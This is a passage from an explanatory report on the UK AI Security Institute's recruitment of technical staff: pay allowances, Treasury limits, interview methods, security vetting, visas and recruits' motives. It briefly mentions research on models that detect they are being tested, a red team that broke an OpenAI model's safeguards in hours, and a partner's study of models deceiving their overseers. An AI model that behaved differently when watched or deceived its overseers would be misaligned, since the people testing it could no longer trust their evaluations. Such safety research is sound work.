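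The Institute says it stays outside the framework because the jobs need in-depth expertise in frontier AI safety, robustness and advanced AI architectures. That fairly describes a scientist who designs attacks on a model's safeguards. The Institute used the same sentence in its June 2026 software engineering advert, where it fits less well. That job involved building tools for running evaluations and hosting models, and the requirements were mostly Python, production-quality code and teamwork. Software developer was also one of the framework's original six jobs. A better reason for keeping these posts outside the framework is that AI companies hire the same engineers.

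### Who approves the pay

Below the senior civil service, each department sets its own pay within limits that the Cabinet Office and the Treasury set every year. Under the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Pay Remit Guidance 2026 to 2027* (2026), a department can increase its total pay costs by up to 3.5%, and its Secretary of State approves how it divides the money. A department can use an allowance to pay someone more than the range for their grade permits, but new allowances and increases to existing ones count towards the 3.5% limit.

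To go over the limit, a department needs approval from the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, the minister responsible for public spending. If its case is based on recruitment, it has to show that its recruitment difficulties are exceptional, that pay is a cause of them, and that they severely threaten its services. It also has to find savings that cover the cost in the medium term. Officials can approve a case without a minister only if it covers a group of fewer than 500 staff and the increase is less than 1% above the limit.

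The government does not appear to have published its decision on the Institute's allowance, so it is unclear which of these routes DSIT took. The early team was small enough that DSIT might not have needed special approval. In 2023–24 the main limit was 4.5% of the pay bill. If DSIT's 1,500 or so civil servants earned an average of £50,000, which is only a guess, the pay bill was £75 million and the limit was about £3.4 million. Allowances of £50,000 for 20 researchers would have cost £1 million, which was within the limit but would have left less for everyone else's pay rise. The same allowance for 100 people would have cost £5 million, about one and a half times the limit.

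Once an allowance exists, hiring another person on the same terms should not count as a pay increase, because the Cabinet Office measures increases against what a department would pay its expected workforce at existing rates. Raising the five levels would count, which may be one reason they have not changed. Moving money from the allowance to base salary, as the Institute did in 2026, does not add to the total. It raises the employer's pension contributions, but the Cabinet Office excludes those from its calculation.

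Staying outside the DDaT framework puts the Institute at a disadvantage under the 3.5% limit. Allowances under the framework do not count towards the limit, and the Government Chief People Officer (a central civil service post) or an equivalent official can approve a department's use of the framework for standard digital roles. The published rules mention no exemption from the limit for the Institute's own, larger allowance.

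The AI Security Institute was still working on its pay in July 2026, when it advertised the post of *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*. The successful applicant would contribute to "complex pay proposals", develop "non-standard reward approaches" and deal with senior people across government. The Institute listed this work among the top priorities of its Director and its chief technical officer, which suggests that they did not think the existing offer was good enough.

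### The Treasury's threshold

HM Treasury's *Guidance for the approval of senior pay* (2025) separately requires the Chief Secretary's approval for any new central government appointment worth more than £174,000 a year. For senior civil service posts, the Chief Secretary has delegated some of these decisions to the service's chief operating officer. Allowances count towards the total, but normal pension contributions do not. Level 7, at £145,000, is £29,000 below the threshold.

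Markson (2025), in *Treasury hikes threshold for when new salaries require senior minister's approval*, reported that the Treasury had raised the threshold from £150,000 to £174,000. No document shows whether the Institute set Level 7 at £145,000 to stay below the old threshold and avoid asking a minister. The Institute was still advertising the same top level more than a year after the increase, so even if the old threshold had once held Level 7 down, something else was doing so by then.

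In its August 2025 advert, *Research Director*, the AI Security Institute gave £105,000 to £145,000 as the usual pay for its senior technical staff but said it would consider more for this post. The Treasury's controls do not cap pay, as HM Treasury's *Senior Pay Guidance 2023* (2023) had already explained when the government was setting up the Taskforce. Above £174,000, though, the Institute would have difficulty using allowances, its usual method, because the Treasury does not normally accept them in such packages without an exceptional business reason. Departments also have to allow at least three weeks for a decision.

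A public body can take on someone who earns more than this through secondment. When a private company lends an employee, only the part of the salary that the public body repays counts towards the threshold. In the Treasury's example, someone earning £250,000 moves to a public body for a year, the body repays the company £100,000, and the secondment does not need the Chief Secretary's approval. An AI company could lend the Institute a researcher on those terms, although it would be paying most of the salary of someone who might test its models.

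### Colleagues, senior officials and companies

The Institute pays its non-technical staff on ordinary civil service scales. In August 2026 its *Head of Finance and Business Services AISI* post had a salary of £69,675 to £82,860. A Level 6 scientist has a base salary within that range, but their total pay is at least £42,000 above the top of it. A Level 4 researcher has a base salary of £47,355 but starts on £85,000 in total, which is also above the head of finance's maximum.

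Senior officials' pay is closer to the researchers'. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's advert *Director AISI* offered £100,000 to £162,500 for a Director to run the Institute jointly with its Chief Research Officer. A new Level 5 researcher could therefore earn £5,000 more than a Director at the bottom of that range. The Cabinet Office sets senior civil service pay centrally, and its *SCS Pay 2026/27 Practitioner Guide* (2026) requires departments to get its agreement before departing from the year's approach. The Director's advert mentions no allowance, and the pension contribution applies to the full salary, so a Director on £145,000 would cost the Institute about £20,400 a year more in pension than a Level 7 researcher on the same total pay.

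Pay at frontier AI companies is harder to compare, because the Institute pays in cash and much of the companies' pay can be equity, meaning shares or options to buy them. Employees usually receive equity over several years, and if the company is not on a stock exchange, they can sell only when the company allows it. A grant worth £400,000 over four years adds £100,000 a year on paper, but it may end up worth several times that or nothing.

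The Institute cannot offer equity, so the fairest comparison with companies starts with cash. At Level 7, the salary and employer's pension contribution together come to about £166,600. A London company that offers a salary above that pays more than the Institute even before adding a pension, bonus or shares. A lower offer may still be worth more to a candidate who expects the company's shares to rise. The Institute does not claim in its adverts to match company pay. The allowance reduces the pay cut for someone who already wants to work there, and the Institute relies on its mission and its access to models to make up for the remainder.

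The allowance has done more to close the pay gap with ordinary technology employers. The Stack, a trade publication, described the government in 2024 as working around its fixed pay bands. It gave the example of a lead for safeguards analysis at the Institute, a role with the same base salary and allowance as a senior research scientist that year.

### Unequal pay, precedent and security

People who work side by side at the Institute can have the same grade and very different pay. The difference is easiest to defend where it reflects the market, since many employers pay finance managers civil service rates but few pay frontier AI researchers that little. But the Institute also offers the allowance for some roles other than researcher. Its April 2026 advert, *Technical Programme Manager AISI*, included an allowance of at least £42,505 at Level 4. Programme managers for technical projects may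 be hard to find, but the head of finance could reasonably ask for evidence that they are that much harder to find than good accountants. The Cabinet Office requires departments to assess the effect on equality when they make a business case for higher pay. If DSIT carried out such an assessment for the Institute, publishing it would help to answer complaints about the difference in pay.

A smaller problem is that outsiders cannot tell whether the Institute pays similar technical staff alike, because it has not published criteria for each level. It sets each salary by the scope of the job and the person's experience, and its recruitment team explains the benchmarking to candidates. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so the whole difference in pay between them is allowance.

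Other departments have reason to worry about precedent. A Home Office software engineer at Grade 7 can earn at most £80,400, while the Institute might offer the same person over £100,000. The Cabinet Office tells departments to consider whether higher pay in one of them will make them compete with each other for the same skills. The Institute's terms limit this to some extent. Under its 2024 advert, existing civil servants could join only on loan, so they keep a job in their old department and agree with it what grade they will return to. Cost is a weaker objection. At the September 2026 rates, allowances for 100 staff would come to between £2.5 million and £7 million a year, depending on their levels. The greater risk is that other specialists will make the same case, since cyber security experts and data scientists can also point to better offers elsewhere. Refusing them becomes harder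 as the Institute uses the allowance for more jobs that exist across government.

The main risk for recipients is that an allowance can be easier to take away than a salary. The Home Office's allowance is not part of the employment contract, and the department reviews it every year and can reduce or withdraw it at any time. The Institute does not state in its adverts whether its own allowance works the same way. If it does, a Level 7 researcher's pay could in principle fall from £145,000 to £74,605.

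Such a sudden cut is unlikely, because the Institute would lose the people it had struggled to hire. Short contracts reduce the risk further. In a December 2024 advert, the AI Safety Institute offered terms of 18 to 24 months, and few governments would redesign a pay scheme and apply it to existing staff in that time. The risk is greater for anyone who stays on, especially as the Institute's move from DSIT to the Cabinet Office puts its pay under a different department. The 2026 rise in base salaries gives them some protection, because it moved £5,835 of a Level 7 researcher's pay from the allowance into base salary. A written guarantee of the allowance for the length of the contract would protect them more, and would cost the Institute nothing unless it intended to cut their pay.

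## How candidates are selected and how fast

The Institute tests researchers on coding and research judgement, in a process closer to a technology company's than to an ordinary civil service interview. It can select them quickly because it has permission to hire without an open competition. It has less control over when they start, because they still have to pass background checks and many need security clearance or a visa.

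### A technical application

On its careers page, the AI Security Institute asks applicants for technical jobs to send a CV and a short written statement. Those who get through take one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test. They also have two to four interviews, including a conversation with the leadership. The Institute adapts these stages to the job and the candidate.

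The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert of June 2026 was for a job on the Model Transparency team, which studies whether safety tests still work when a model can detect that someone is testing it. Candidates could expect some or all of six stages, in this order: a CV review, a screening call, a technical assessment, a research interview, a behavioural interview and a final interview with senior leaders.

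The Institute wanted scientists with "good research taste", by which it meant knowing what is important, choosing productive directions and avoiding dead ends. Scientists also had to write convincing research proposals and find flaws in claims that a model is safe. Engineers needed production-quality Python, experience of working with language models at scale and an understanding of what scientists need from their tools. Everyone had to be able to direct AI agents and check their work. Applicants who fell between the two roles could say which one they leaned towards.

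### The standard method and the STAR format

Most civil service jobs use Success Profiles, a framework that lets the department choose what to assess from a list that includes behaviours, experience and technical skills. The Institute used it in spring 2026 to find a temporary head for its own recruiting and operations team. Candidates sent a CV and a statement of up to 750 words, as set out in the AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* advert. A panel then questioned the shortlisted candidates on three behaviours: leadership, making effective decisions and seeing the big picture.

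Candidates usually use the STAR format (situation, task, action, result) to answer questions about behaviours. For a question about making decisions, a candidate might describe a project that was running late (situation), their responsibility for rescuing it (task), the features they cut (action) and the date they delivered it (result).

The AI Security Institute tells applicants for non-technical roles that it does not require STAR "or other rigid formats", though its interviews still follow civil service requirements. It is probably no stricter with researchers, but they still face some questions about behaviour, because the Civil Service Commission made behavioural interviews a condition of letting the Institute appoint people without an open competition.

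STAR gives a panel comparable answers to score and makes candidates explain what they did themselves, which is useful when a research paper has 20 authors. But a researcher who spent a year showing that a promising idea does not work may have no impressive result to report, even if their judgement was excellent. The format also favours people who have practised it, as many civil servants have and most machine learning researchers have not. And it reveals little about how someone would approach an unsolved problem, though much of the work of designing an evaluation involves doing so.

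The Institute's technical stages have weaknesses too. A coding test shows whether candidates can write working software, but not whether they would choose the right experiment. If they take it at home, an AI system may have written much of the answer. The Institute lets applicants use AI in their applications as long as their statements are truthful and come from their own experience. That rule works for written statements but doesn't specify how much help is acceptable in a coding test.

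A research interview is a better test of judgement, but it depends heavily on the interviewer, who may prefer candidates who already agree about which problems matter. The AI Security Institute also asked for a track record of publications, blog posts or other public work. This requirement can disadvantage the people the Institute most wants, because researchers at AI companies often cannot publish their best work.

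Departments can test research judgement under Success Profiles, the standard framework. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute used it to recruit leaders for research teams, advertising the *Workstream Lead* role at £125,000 to £135,000. The Institute assessed experience and technical skills but not behaviours. Shortlisted candidates had to present their strategy for a research area for 30 to 45 minutes and then answer the panel's questions. The Institute ran this demanding test under the normal rules on merit and open competition. The framework may therefore have been less of an obstacle to good selection than the usual ways of applying it.

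### The recruiting operation

In January 2024 the AI Safety Institute took applications for all ten of its advertised technical jobs through Civil Service Jobs. By July it was also taking them through Greenhouse, a commercial system that many technology companies use to track candidates. The AI Security Institute's *AISI Research Unit Application Privacy Notice* (2024) states that candidates can apply through either site and that the Institute moves all applications into Greenhouse. Greenhouse supplies the software and has no part in judging candidates.

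Successful candidates accept the offer and complete the remaining steps on Civil Service Jobs. DSIT's recruiters create an account there for those who applied through Greenhouse. The Institute has therefore replaced the government's system only for the part of the process in which it competes for candidates.

The Institute also writes broader adverts than most departments do. People at every level of seniority could apply through its single *Cyber Security researcher* advert, and a "dedicated talent partner" guided each candidate through the assessment. The Institute did the same for software engineers in 2026, from junior to staff level (a senior technical grade at technology companies). In an ordinary competition, the department fixes the grade first, so a candidate who misjudges their own level may apply for the wrong job. With a broad advert, the Institute can decide a candidate's seniority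 after meeting them.

People who do not fit any current vacancy can register an interest. Four of the eight listings on the AI Security Institute's Greenhouse page in October 2026 were for this purpose. One, an *Expression of Interest* in controls and forensics for AI agents, was for researchers whose ideas might be needed more than a year later. Recruiters would contact them if a suitable role came up at the Institute or in a related government team. The Institute also keeps unsuccessful applicants' contact details for a year, unless they object, so that it can invite them to apply again. A research team that gets approval for a new post can therefore start with people it already knows about.

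The Talent & Operations directorate does all this work, and also covers finance, personnel, offices and security engineering. According to the AI Safety Institute, its recruiters seek out people "who would not normally be available to government", such as researchers at frontier AI companies and people who have built start-ups. Ordinary civil service recruitment mostly waits for people to answer an advert, but many of the researchers the Institute wants already have good jobs and may never look at one. The deputy director oversees the Institute's presence at conferences and in the AI safety community, and has to be "comfortable not making a hire rather than making a mediocre one".

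Applicants for the deputy director post had to hold active Security Check clearance. That ruled out most people who recruit for AI companies, although the Institute listed experience of competing with the private sector for specialists as desirable. The post covered someone's parental leave, so there may not have been time to vet an outsider.

### What is known about speed

The best-known figure for recruitment speed is 11 weeks. In September 2023 Hogarth reported that the Frontier AI Taskforce had taken that long to assemble researchers with over 50 years of combined experience at the frontier of AI. In June, DSIT's one researcher had three years. This was fast for a government department, but the total doesn't show how many people were hired, since five veterans or 17 people with three years each could have reached it. Some of the people Hogarth announced had also yet to arrive, including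 a research director who "will join" from Oxford and keep his university post. The figure measures how long it took to put a team together, and an individual applicant may have waited much more or much less.

Later reports count people who had started. Hogarth's February progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024), counted 23 technical researchers "onboarded", and the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) counted over 30 by May. These figures are better evidence than a list of names, but they don't show how long each person waited either, because an organisation can take on someone new every week even if each of them applied six months earlier.

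The Institute does not appear to have published its average time from application to offer, or from offer to first day. The Civil Service Commission's figure of one week is what these candidates expected from other employers, not how long the Institute took.

If each stage took a week to arrange and complete, the process would take about three to six weeks after the CV review, depending on the number of stages. It could be faster if several interviews took place on one day, or slower if an interviewer was busy. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute told candidates on its *Apply to join AISI* page that it assessed all applications on a rolling basis and that they should apply as soon as possible. Some adverts in 2026 had closing dates, which could make early applicants wait if the Institute wanted to compare them with later ones.

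A notice period can delay a candidate's start even when the Institute decides quickly. For example, an engineer who gets an offer four weeks after applying and has to give three months' notice will start about 17 weeks after applying. The quick decision still matters, because the engineer can consider the offer while other employers are still deciding.

A Security Check took 59 days on average in the National Audit Office's 2023 figures, so this engineer could be cleared before the notice period ends, with no added delay. But if the job depends on passing the check, a cautious person will wait for the result before resigning, and the check and notice period will then take about five months in total.

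### Checks before and after the offer

Every recruit must pass the Baseline Personnel Security Standard before the Institute can appoint them. This check covers identity, the right to work in the UK, employment history and unspent criminal convictions, but it is not a formal security clearance. Three levels of national security vetting are relevant to the Institute's jobs. The table shows what each level involves, according to the government's guidance, *National security vetting*, and the residence the Institute says each usually requires.

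| Check | What it adds | What it is for | Usual UK residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline standard | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | Official information | No set period |
| Counter Terrorist Check | Security questionnaire, spent convictions, MI5 records | Work near public figures at risk, or with material useful to terrorists | 2 years or more, recent |
| Security Check | Credit and financial history | Regular access to secret material | 2 years or more, recent |
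| Developed Vetting | Full review of finances, detailed interview, interviews with referees | Regular access to top secret material | 10 years or more |

The residence periods exist because checks of British police, credit and MI5 files reveal little about someone who has never lived in Britain. The periods are not fixed, and vary even between the AI Security Institute's own adverts. Under its July 2026 advert for *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, the job was conditional on a Security Check, and applicants should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years, rather than two. The Institute offered to sponsor people who had no clearance yet.

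Most research jobs require less security vetting. The Model Transparency team required only the baseline standard, with a "strong preference" for people eligible for the Counter Terrorist Check. The Institute can therefore recruit a researcher from abroad and keep them away from classified work. Someone with only the baseline check can see secret material only in exceptional cases, under supervision and with written authorisation. They could build a test of whether a model helps people make chemical weapons, but they might not be able to compare it with what the intelligence agencies know.

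### Nationality and visas

A foreign recruit needs permission to work in the UK under immigration law and separate permission to work for the government under the civil service nationality rules. A Canadian meets the nationality rules because Canada is in the Commonwealth, but may still need a visa. An American usually has to obtain both permissions.

The Cabinet Office's *Annex A* (2023) sets out the nationality rules. By law, the civil service is generally open only to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and British protected persons (a small category left over from the empire). Many European and some Turkish nationals also qualify through rights they held before the end of 2020. A department can issue a certificate to employ someone else if no suitably qualified UK national is available, or if the person has exceptional qualifications or experience. It can also certify a whole type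 of work for which there are too few suitable UK nationals. Each certificate needs the consent of the Minister for the Civil Service and lasts up to five years.

Frontier AI research fits these conditions well. A department would find it much harder to argue that no British finance manager was available. This probably explains why the Institute can hire almost any nationality for technical roles but must apply the standard rules to other posts. The Institute does not state which legal route it uses, and in 2024 it also offered secondment to people who did not meet the requirements. The government must give Parliament a yearly list of certificates and the number of people employed under them, so outsiders should be able to check whether the Institute relies on them.

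Some technical posts are not open to all nationalities. The AI Security Institute applied the standard nationality rules when it recruited workstream leads, and told candidates that DSIT could not sponsor visas for the campaign. The role was at least as technical as many that are open to all nationalities, but the Institute filled it through the ordinary civil service route. Overseas candidates therefore can't assume from the careers page that a technical job is open to them.

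The careers page may also mislead some applicants for non-technical jobs. It lists indefinite leave to remain, the right to live in the UK permanently, as one way to meet the requirements. Under the Cabinet Office rules, that status helps mainly people who were eligible for the post-Brexit EU Settlement Scheme. An American who had gained it through work would generally not qualify.

Ministers can also reserve certain posts for UK nationals, including posts with access to intelligence or other information that could damage national security. Irish and Commonwealth citizens cannot hold these posts, and neither can a foreign researcher with a certificate.

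### A researcher arriving from California

The example here is an American machine learning researcher who lives in San Francisco, has no other nationality and has never lived in the UK. The jobs below were all advertised in 2026.

| Post | Nationality rule | Clearance | Could they take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research scientist or engineer, Model Transparency | Any nationality considered | Baseline; Counter Terrorist Check preferred | Yes, with a visa |
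| Research engineer, security | Any nationality considered | Security Check, normally after 5 years in the UK | Very unlikely |
| Workstream lead | Standard | Security Check | No |
| Deputy director, Talent & Operations | Standard | Active Security Check | No |
| Director | Standard | Security Check | No |

The researcher could therefore do the Institute's core technical work but could not lead the organisation, and might not be able to lead one of its teams. They would also have to move, because the Model Transparency job required three days a week in person and allowed only occasional remote work. Their lack of UK residence would count against them if they were closely matched with a candidate who could pass the Counter Terrorist Check.

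The researcher might qualify for a Security Check after two years in Britain, based on the careers page's figure, which would remove some of these limits. But an appointment made without an open competition also normally ends after two years, so their contract could run out just as they became eligible for more sensitive work.

A British researcher returning after ten years in California would need no visa and would meet the nationality rules for every post in the table. But they too would lack recent UK residence, so they might have to wait before taking a job that required clearance. The security rules can therefore exclude a returning British citizen from a post that a foreign researcher already living in London could take.

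### The San Francisco office

In May 2024 the government announced that the Institute would open an office in San Francisco that summer, allowing it to hire researchers there without moving them. TechRadar's *UK AI Safety Institute to open new US office* reported that the Institute would recruit an initial technical team under a research director. The office was also meant to bring the Institute closer to the large AI companies and to its American counterpart. In the Institute's progress report, Hogarth promised that people would "soon" be able to work for it in Silicon Valley and that it would advertise jobs there.

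An office in California would have avoided several of the obstacles. Americans would not have needed a UK visa or had to move their families. The nationality rules would have been easier to meet, because the *Aliens' Employment Act 1955* allows the government to employ foreign nationals in suitable work abroad if it appoints them there. Clearance would have remained a problem, since working for the British government in San Francisco does not count as living in Britain. The office would also have been recruiting in the same city as some of the companies it was competing with, where its salaries would have looked least attractive.

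It is unclear whether the San Francisco office ever opened. The government does not appear to have announced an opening, a first group of staff or a decision to abandon the plan. All eight listings on the AI Security Institute's Greenhouse page in October 2026 were in London. In November the careers page offered London or government offices in Birmingham, Cardiff, Darlington, Edinburgh, Salford and Bristol, and did not mention San Francisco. A small team could exist there without any vacancies, but by then the Institute was not offering the office to new applicants, so someone in California who wanted to join had to move to Britain.

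## Who joined, from where, and what persuaded them

Ian Hogarth, chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce, wrote that its hardest challenge was persuading leading AI researchers to join the government. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote in the Taskforce's second progress report, on 30 October 2023. The talent allowance later made pay more competitive, but the Institute still pays senior researchers far less than an AI company might.

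Hogarth's argument holds only if some researchers care more about influence than pay, government can offer them influence and access they would not get at a company or a university, and there are enough such researchers to staff a research institute. Hogarth also noted that leading AI organisations attract researchers with prestige and the chance to learn, so someone indifferent to money might still have turned the Taskforce down.

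### What recruits said about their reasons

The fullest account by a recruit is Geoffrey Irving's essay *Why I joined AISI*, which the Institute published in October 2024. Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became a research director at the Institute, and later its chief scientist. He gave two main reasons for moving. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI, so he wanted governments to help companies and society coordinate on safer decisions. He also expected to achieve more at the Institute than in a company's safety team, because very few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought the Institute was the better choice.

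Irving also wrote that his work at AI companies had made him uneasy, because safety research there can speed up AI progress as well as make AI safer. He thought the arguments for doing it were often correct but found them hard to live with day to day. Moving to the Institute relieved this unease, which higher pay at a company could not have done.

Jade Leung took a large pay cut when she left OpenAI in October 2023 (Perrigo, 2024, *Jade Leung*). She left mainly because she thought a body that represents the public, rather than the companies that build the models, should decide how AI is governed.

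Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who studied at Harvard, chose the Institute over a technology job in San Francisco. He leads a red team, which attacks AI models to find weaknesses in their safeguards. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that many of his colleagues had given up multimillion-dollar pay packages, and that some called their time in government a "tour of duty". Thinking of the job this way makes the pay cut easier to accept, because it lasts for a two-year contract rather than a whole career.

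These accounts show that some researchers will take less money for this work, but not how many. They all come from people who joined, and Irving's essay ends by inviting readers to apply. Interviews with researchers who considered the Institute but stayed at a company would be more informative, though none appear to have been published.

### What the Institute offered besides pay

The Institute offered researchers five main things other than money:

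- Access to models before release. By January 2025 the Institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025).
- Computing power. The Taskforce helped DSIT and the University of Bristol launch Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer with thousands of the chips used for AI research. It did not yet exist when Hogarth advertised it to researchers in October 2023.
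- Freedom to publish, within limits. The Institute publishes research, but The New York Times reported that it keeps much of its work private, sharing it only with certain companies and government agencies.
- A line to the Prime Minister's office. Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister from the start. In August 2025 Leung became the Prime Minister's AI adviser, as Markson, in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, reported.
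- Strong colleagues. Irving enjoyed working with civil servants, lawyers and policy experts as well as machine learning researchers. He called the food "acceptable".

The Institute had limited access to companies' models. The government first asked companies for their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and would let researchers study how it works inside. The companies refused, and officials privately admitted that asking had been a mistake, TIME reported. The Institute instead tested models on the companies' computers, and the companies agreed not to log the tests. Irving told the magazine that some experiments were possible only inside the companies, given the Institute's access at the time. More than a year later, the Institute's researchers still received no information about how companies trained their leading models.

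The Institute's access to unreleased models was more valuable to academics, few of whom could otherwise test such models, than to the industry researchers it found hardest to recruit. Someone leaving DeepMind gained access to models from several companies but could no longer examine any of them as closely as a company's own staff could.

The Institute's offer of influence over government was stronger. In *Reflections on AISI*, which he wrote in May 2026 as he prepared to leave, Irving recalled that officials had asked him in his first few days to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises that companies made at the 2024 summit in South Korea. He also described unusually direct routes from research to policy and frequent contact with senior decision makers. Much of this happened in private, so outsiders cannot verify it. One public example is the Institute's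 testing of Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company withheld from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities. The Institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely.

The Institute's influence over the companies is less clear. In January 2025 TIME judged that the Institute had not yet proved it could use its tests to make AI systems safer. Davies has since said that companies try to fix the weaknesses his team finds and report back. The Institute still cannot make them do so, and a safety researcher inside a company may have more say over a particular model.

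When Irving left DeepMind, he thought he was setting aside safety research to advise on policy, because most of the research he cared about seemed to need a company's models and computing power. He later called this "a bad take" and said he had underestimated how much independent researchers could do. Some work was still easier in a company, such as experiments that need full-scale training. If other company researchers shared his original view, the Institute may have lost candidates who wrongly thought joining would end their research careers.

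### Whether enough people wanted the job

In February 2024 Hogarth was aiming for 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of that year, and by mid-2026 the Institute had more than 100 technical staff. But it was also paying them a large allowance, so this growth does not show how many people would have joined for the mission alone.

The New York Times reported that recruiting remained a challenge in 2026. It was probably hardest for senior roles. An early-career researcher has less pay to give up and can learn from well-known scientists, a combination Irving thought few employers could match. A research director gives up more money and may have to leave a team they built. When Irving announced his departure, he publicly invited experienced researchers to "come and do my job". The invitation suggests that the Institute could not count on them to apply, though it doesn't prove a shortage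 of candidates.

### Ways into the team

The Taskforce did not ask every recruit to leave their existing job, which made the pay gap less important for some of them.

Yarin Gal became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford, where he led a machine learning group. Academics who keep a university post do not have to abandon their students or give up a permanent job for a new government body that might not last. But the government gets only part of their time, and the Taskforce did not announce how much time Gal would give it. The arrangement continued after the summit, and he was still one of three research directors in February 2024.

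David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, had the narrower job of helping to plan the research programme before the November 2023 summit. He returned to academia and advocacy after about six months. Advisers like him were useful when the Taskforce had to choose its first projects and employed few people qualified to judge them, but they left too soon to be as useful in carrying the projects out.

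Leung and Irving both came from AI companies. Leung had led OpenAI's work on the governance of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most tasks) and had written her Oxford doctorate on AI governance. The Institute appointed her chief technology officer in May 2024. Irving was a machine learning scientist best known for "debate", a proposed way of supervising AI systems more capable than their human overseers. He agreed to join in December 2023, and Hogarth announced his appointment in February. Irving started in April, after a break that included family travel and a mathematics project.

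Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang came on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit they co-founded that develops new ways to govern technology. They were to help develop tests of how AI models affect society. A small non-profit can rarely spare both founders for long, so secondments like theirs were unlikely to supply a large permanent team.

The Taskforce also used partner organisations in place of some staff. It had 11 partners by the end of October 2023, and Hogarth reported more than 20 by the following February. Apollo Research, for example, studied whether models might deceive the people who oversee them. Through its partnership with the security firm Trail of Bits, the Taskforce got help from Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of Codex, a programming model, at OpenAI. The Taskforce could use her expertise without making her a civil servant or fitting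 her salary into a pay band.

Partnerships suited the months before the summit, when the Taskforce needed results faster than it could hire. They were less suited to building lasting expertise in government, because partners' staff take what they learned with them when a project ends. Some partners also worked for the companies whose models the government wanted to test. ARC Evals, for instance, had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic.

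An announced recruit could leave within months, as Rumman Chowdhury did. In October 2023 Hogarth announced that the Taskforce had recruited her, along with Leung, to work on safety infrastructure and AI's effects on society. Chowdhury ran Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and had led a team on machine learning ethics at Twitter. On 5 February 2024, 14 weeks later, Hogarth wrote that she and the Institute would find other ways of collaborating, "in part" so that she could focus on her other projects. He gave no further reason. Buckley (2024), in *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, an article for the trade association techUK, called her departure a notable loss.

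Hogarth described Chowdhury as a research director in February, but he had not used that title in October. He had also introduced her as the current chief executive of Humane Intelligence, so she may never have planned to work for the government full-time. Leung, by contrast, had left her company. In his October summary, Hogarth described both women as "recruited", although the government could expect much more of Leung's time than Chowdhury's.

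### Why senior names came first

In July 2023 Hogarth and Nitarshan Rajkumar, DSIT's first frontier AI researcher, were hiring the Taskforce's early staff. One candidate expected them to make some decent hires, but doubted that they would "ever get someone like Geoffrey Irving". Hogarth told this story in a February 2024 report, where he announced that Irving was joining and urged researchers who would love to work with Irving, Leung, Gal and Chris Summerfield to apply. Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, had just joined to lead research on AI's effects on society.

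The candidate's doubt was reasonable, because a young researcher who left an AI company for an unknown government team risked spending two years under managers who could not judge or improve their work. Joining a respected scientist's team reduced that risk. It also offered some of the prestige and learning that Hogarth saw as the companies' other advantages. Senior researchers could also judge later applicants in research interviews.

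Some evidence suggests that personal networks helped. After visiting the San Francisco Bay Area in autumn 2023, Hogarth wrote that AI researchers there had been telling people they knew to join the Taskforce. Irving later wrote that people often asked why he had moved to government, many because they were considering it themselves. But neither named anyone who joined because of a particular senior hire.

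Hiring senior researchers to attract others made sense, but its effect is unproven. The number of researchers grew from 23 in February 2024 to over 30 by May, but Irving started only in April, and the Institute had also recently become permanent and begun testing models before release. Irving may also have joined partly because the Institute already had good researchers. The Institute could separate these explanations by asking recruits what persuaded them, or by comparing the share of candidates who accepted offers before and after each senior appointment. It does not appear to have published the results of either.

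### Counting years of experience

Hogarth measured the team's progress by its members' combined years of experience in frontier AI, which he called the Institute's "core KPI" (key performance indicator). The total was over 50 in September 2023, 150 by the end of October and 168 in January 2024. When he announced in October that the research team's capacity had tripled, he appears to have meant this total, because he did not say how many people were on the team.

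The total can rise while the team shrinks. In this invented example, six junior researchers leave and two veterans replace them.

| Stage | Researchers | Total years |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, each with 4 years' experience | 10 | 40 |
| After six leave | 4 | 16 |
| After two join with 15 years each | 6 | 46 |

The total has risen by 15%, but the team has shrunk from ten people to six. It might be better at planning research but worse at carrying it out, because it can run fewer experiments.

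The team's total years of experience rise even if nobody joins or leaves. If the Institute keeps its figures up to date, a team of 23 gains almost four years of experience every two months, which could account for about a fifth of the 18-year increase between November and January. The rest is still a real gain, especially if the earlier total included Krueger and Chowdhury, who stepped back at around the same time. Hogarth did not say whether it did.

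He also did not define a year of frontier AI experience, so it is unclear whether a professor who worked for the Institute one day a week would count as much as a full-time engineer, or whether research from before today's large language models would count. The measure does not cover biologists, security specialists or the civil servants who turn test results into advice for ministers. Davies, at 25, would add only a few years, although his team broke through the safeguards on a new OpenAI model in about six hours.

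Hogarth's measure was somewhat useful in 2023, when DSIT's total was three years and the government needed to show companies that it could understand their models. A headcount would have counted a new graduate the same as Irving. But the measure also gave the Taskforce another reason to pursue famous researchers. The number of full-time researchers and their median experience would have been more informative and no harder to collect.

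### The charge of a narrow network

In October 2023 *Cronyism AI Summit Edition*, an investigation by the journalism non-profit The Citizens, argued that the Taskforce drew too heavily on people concerned about catastrophic AI risk. It focused on links to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Its donors fund much of the research on catastrophic AI risk. The Citizens asked why the government had not chosen researchers "with a different outlook", and argued that a focus on distant disasters drew attention away from present harms such as biased algorithms and election disinformation.

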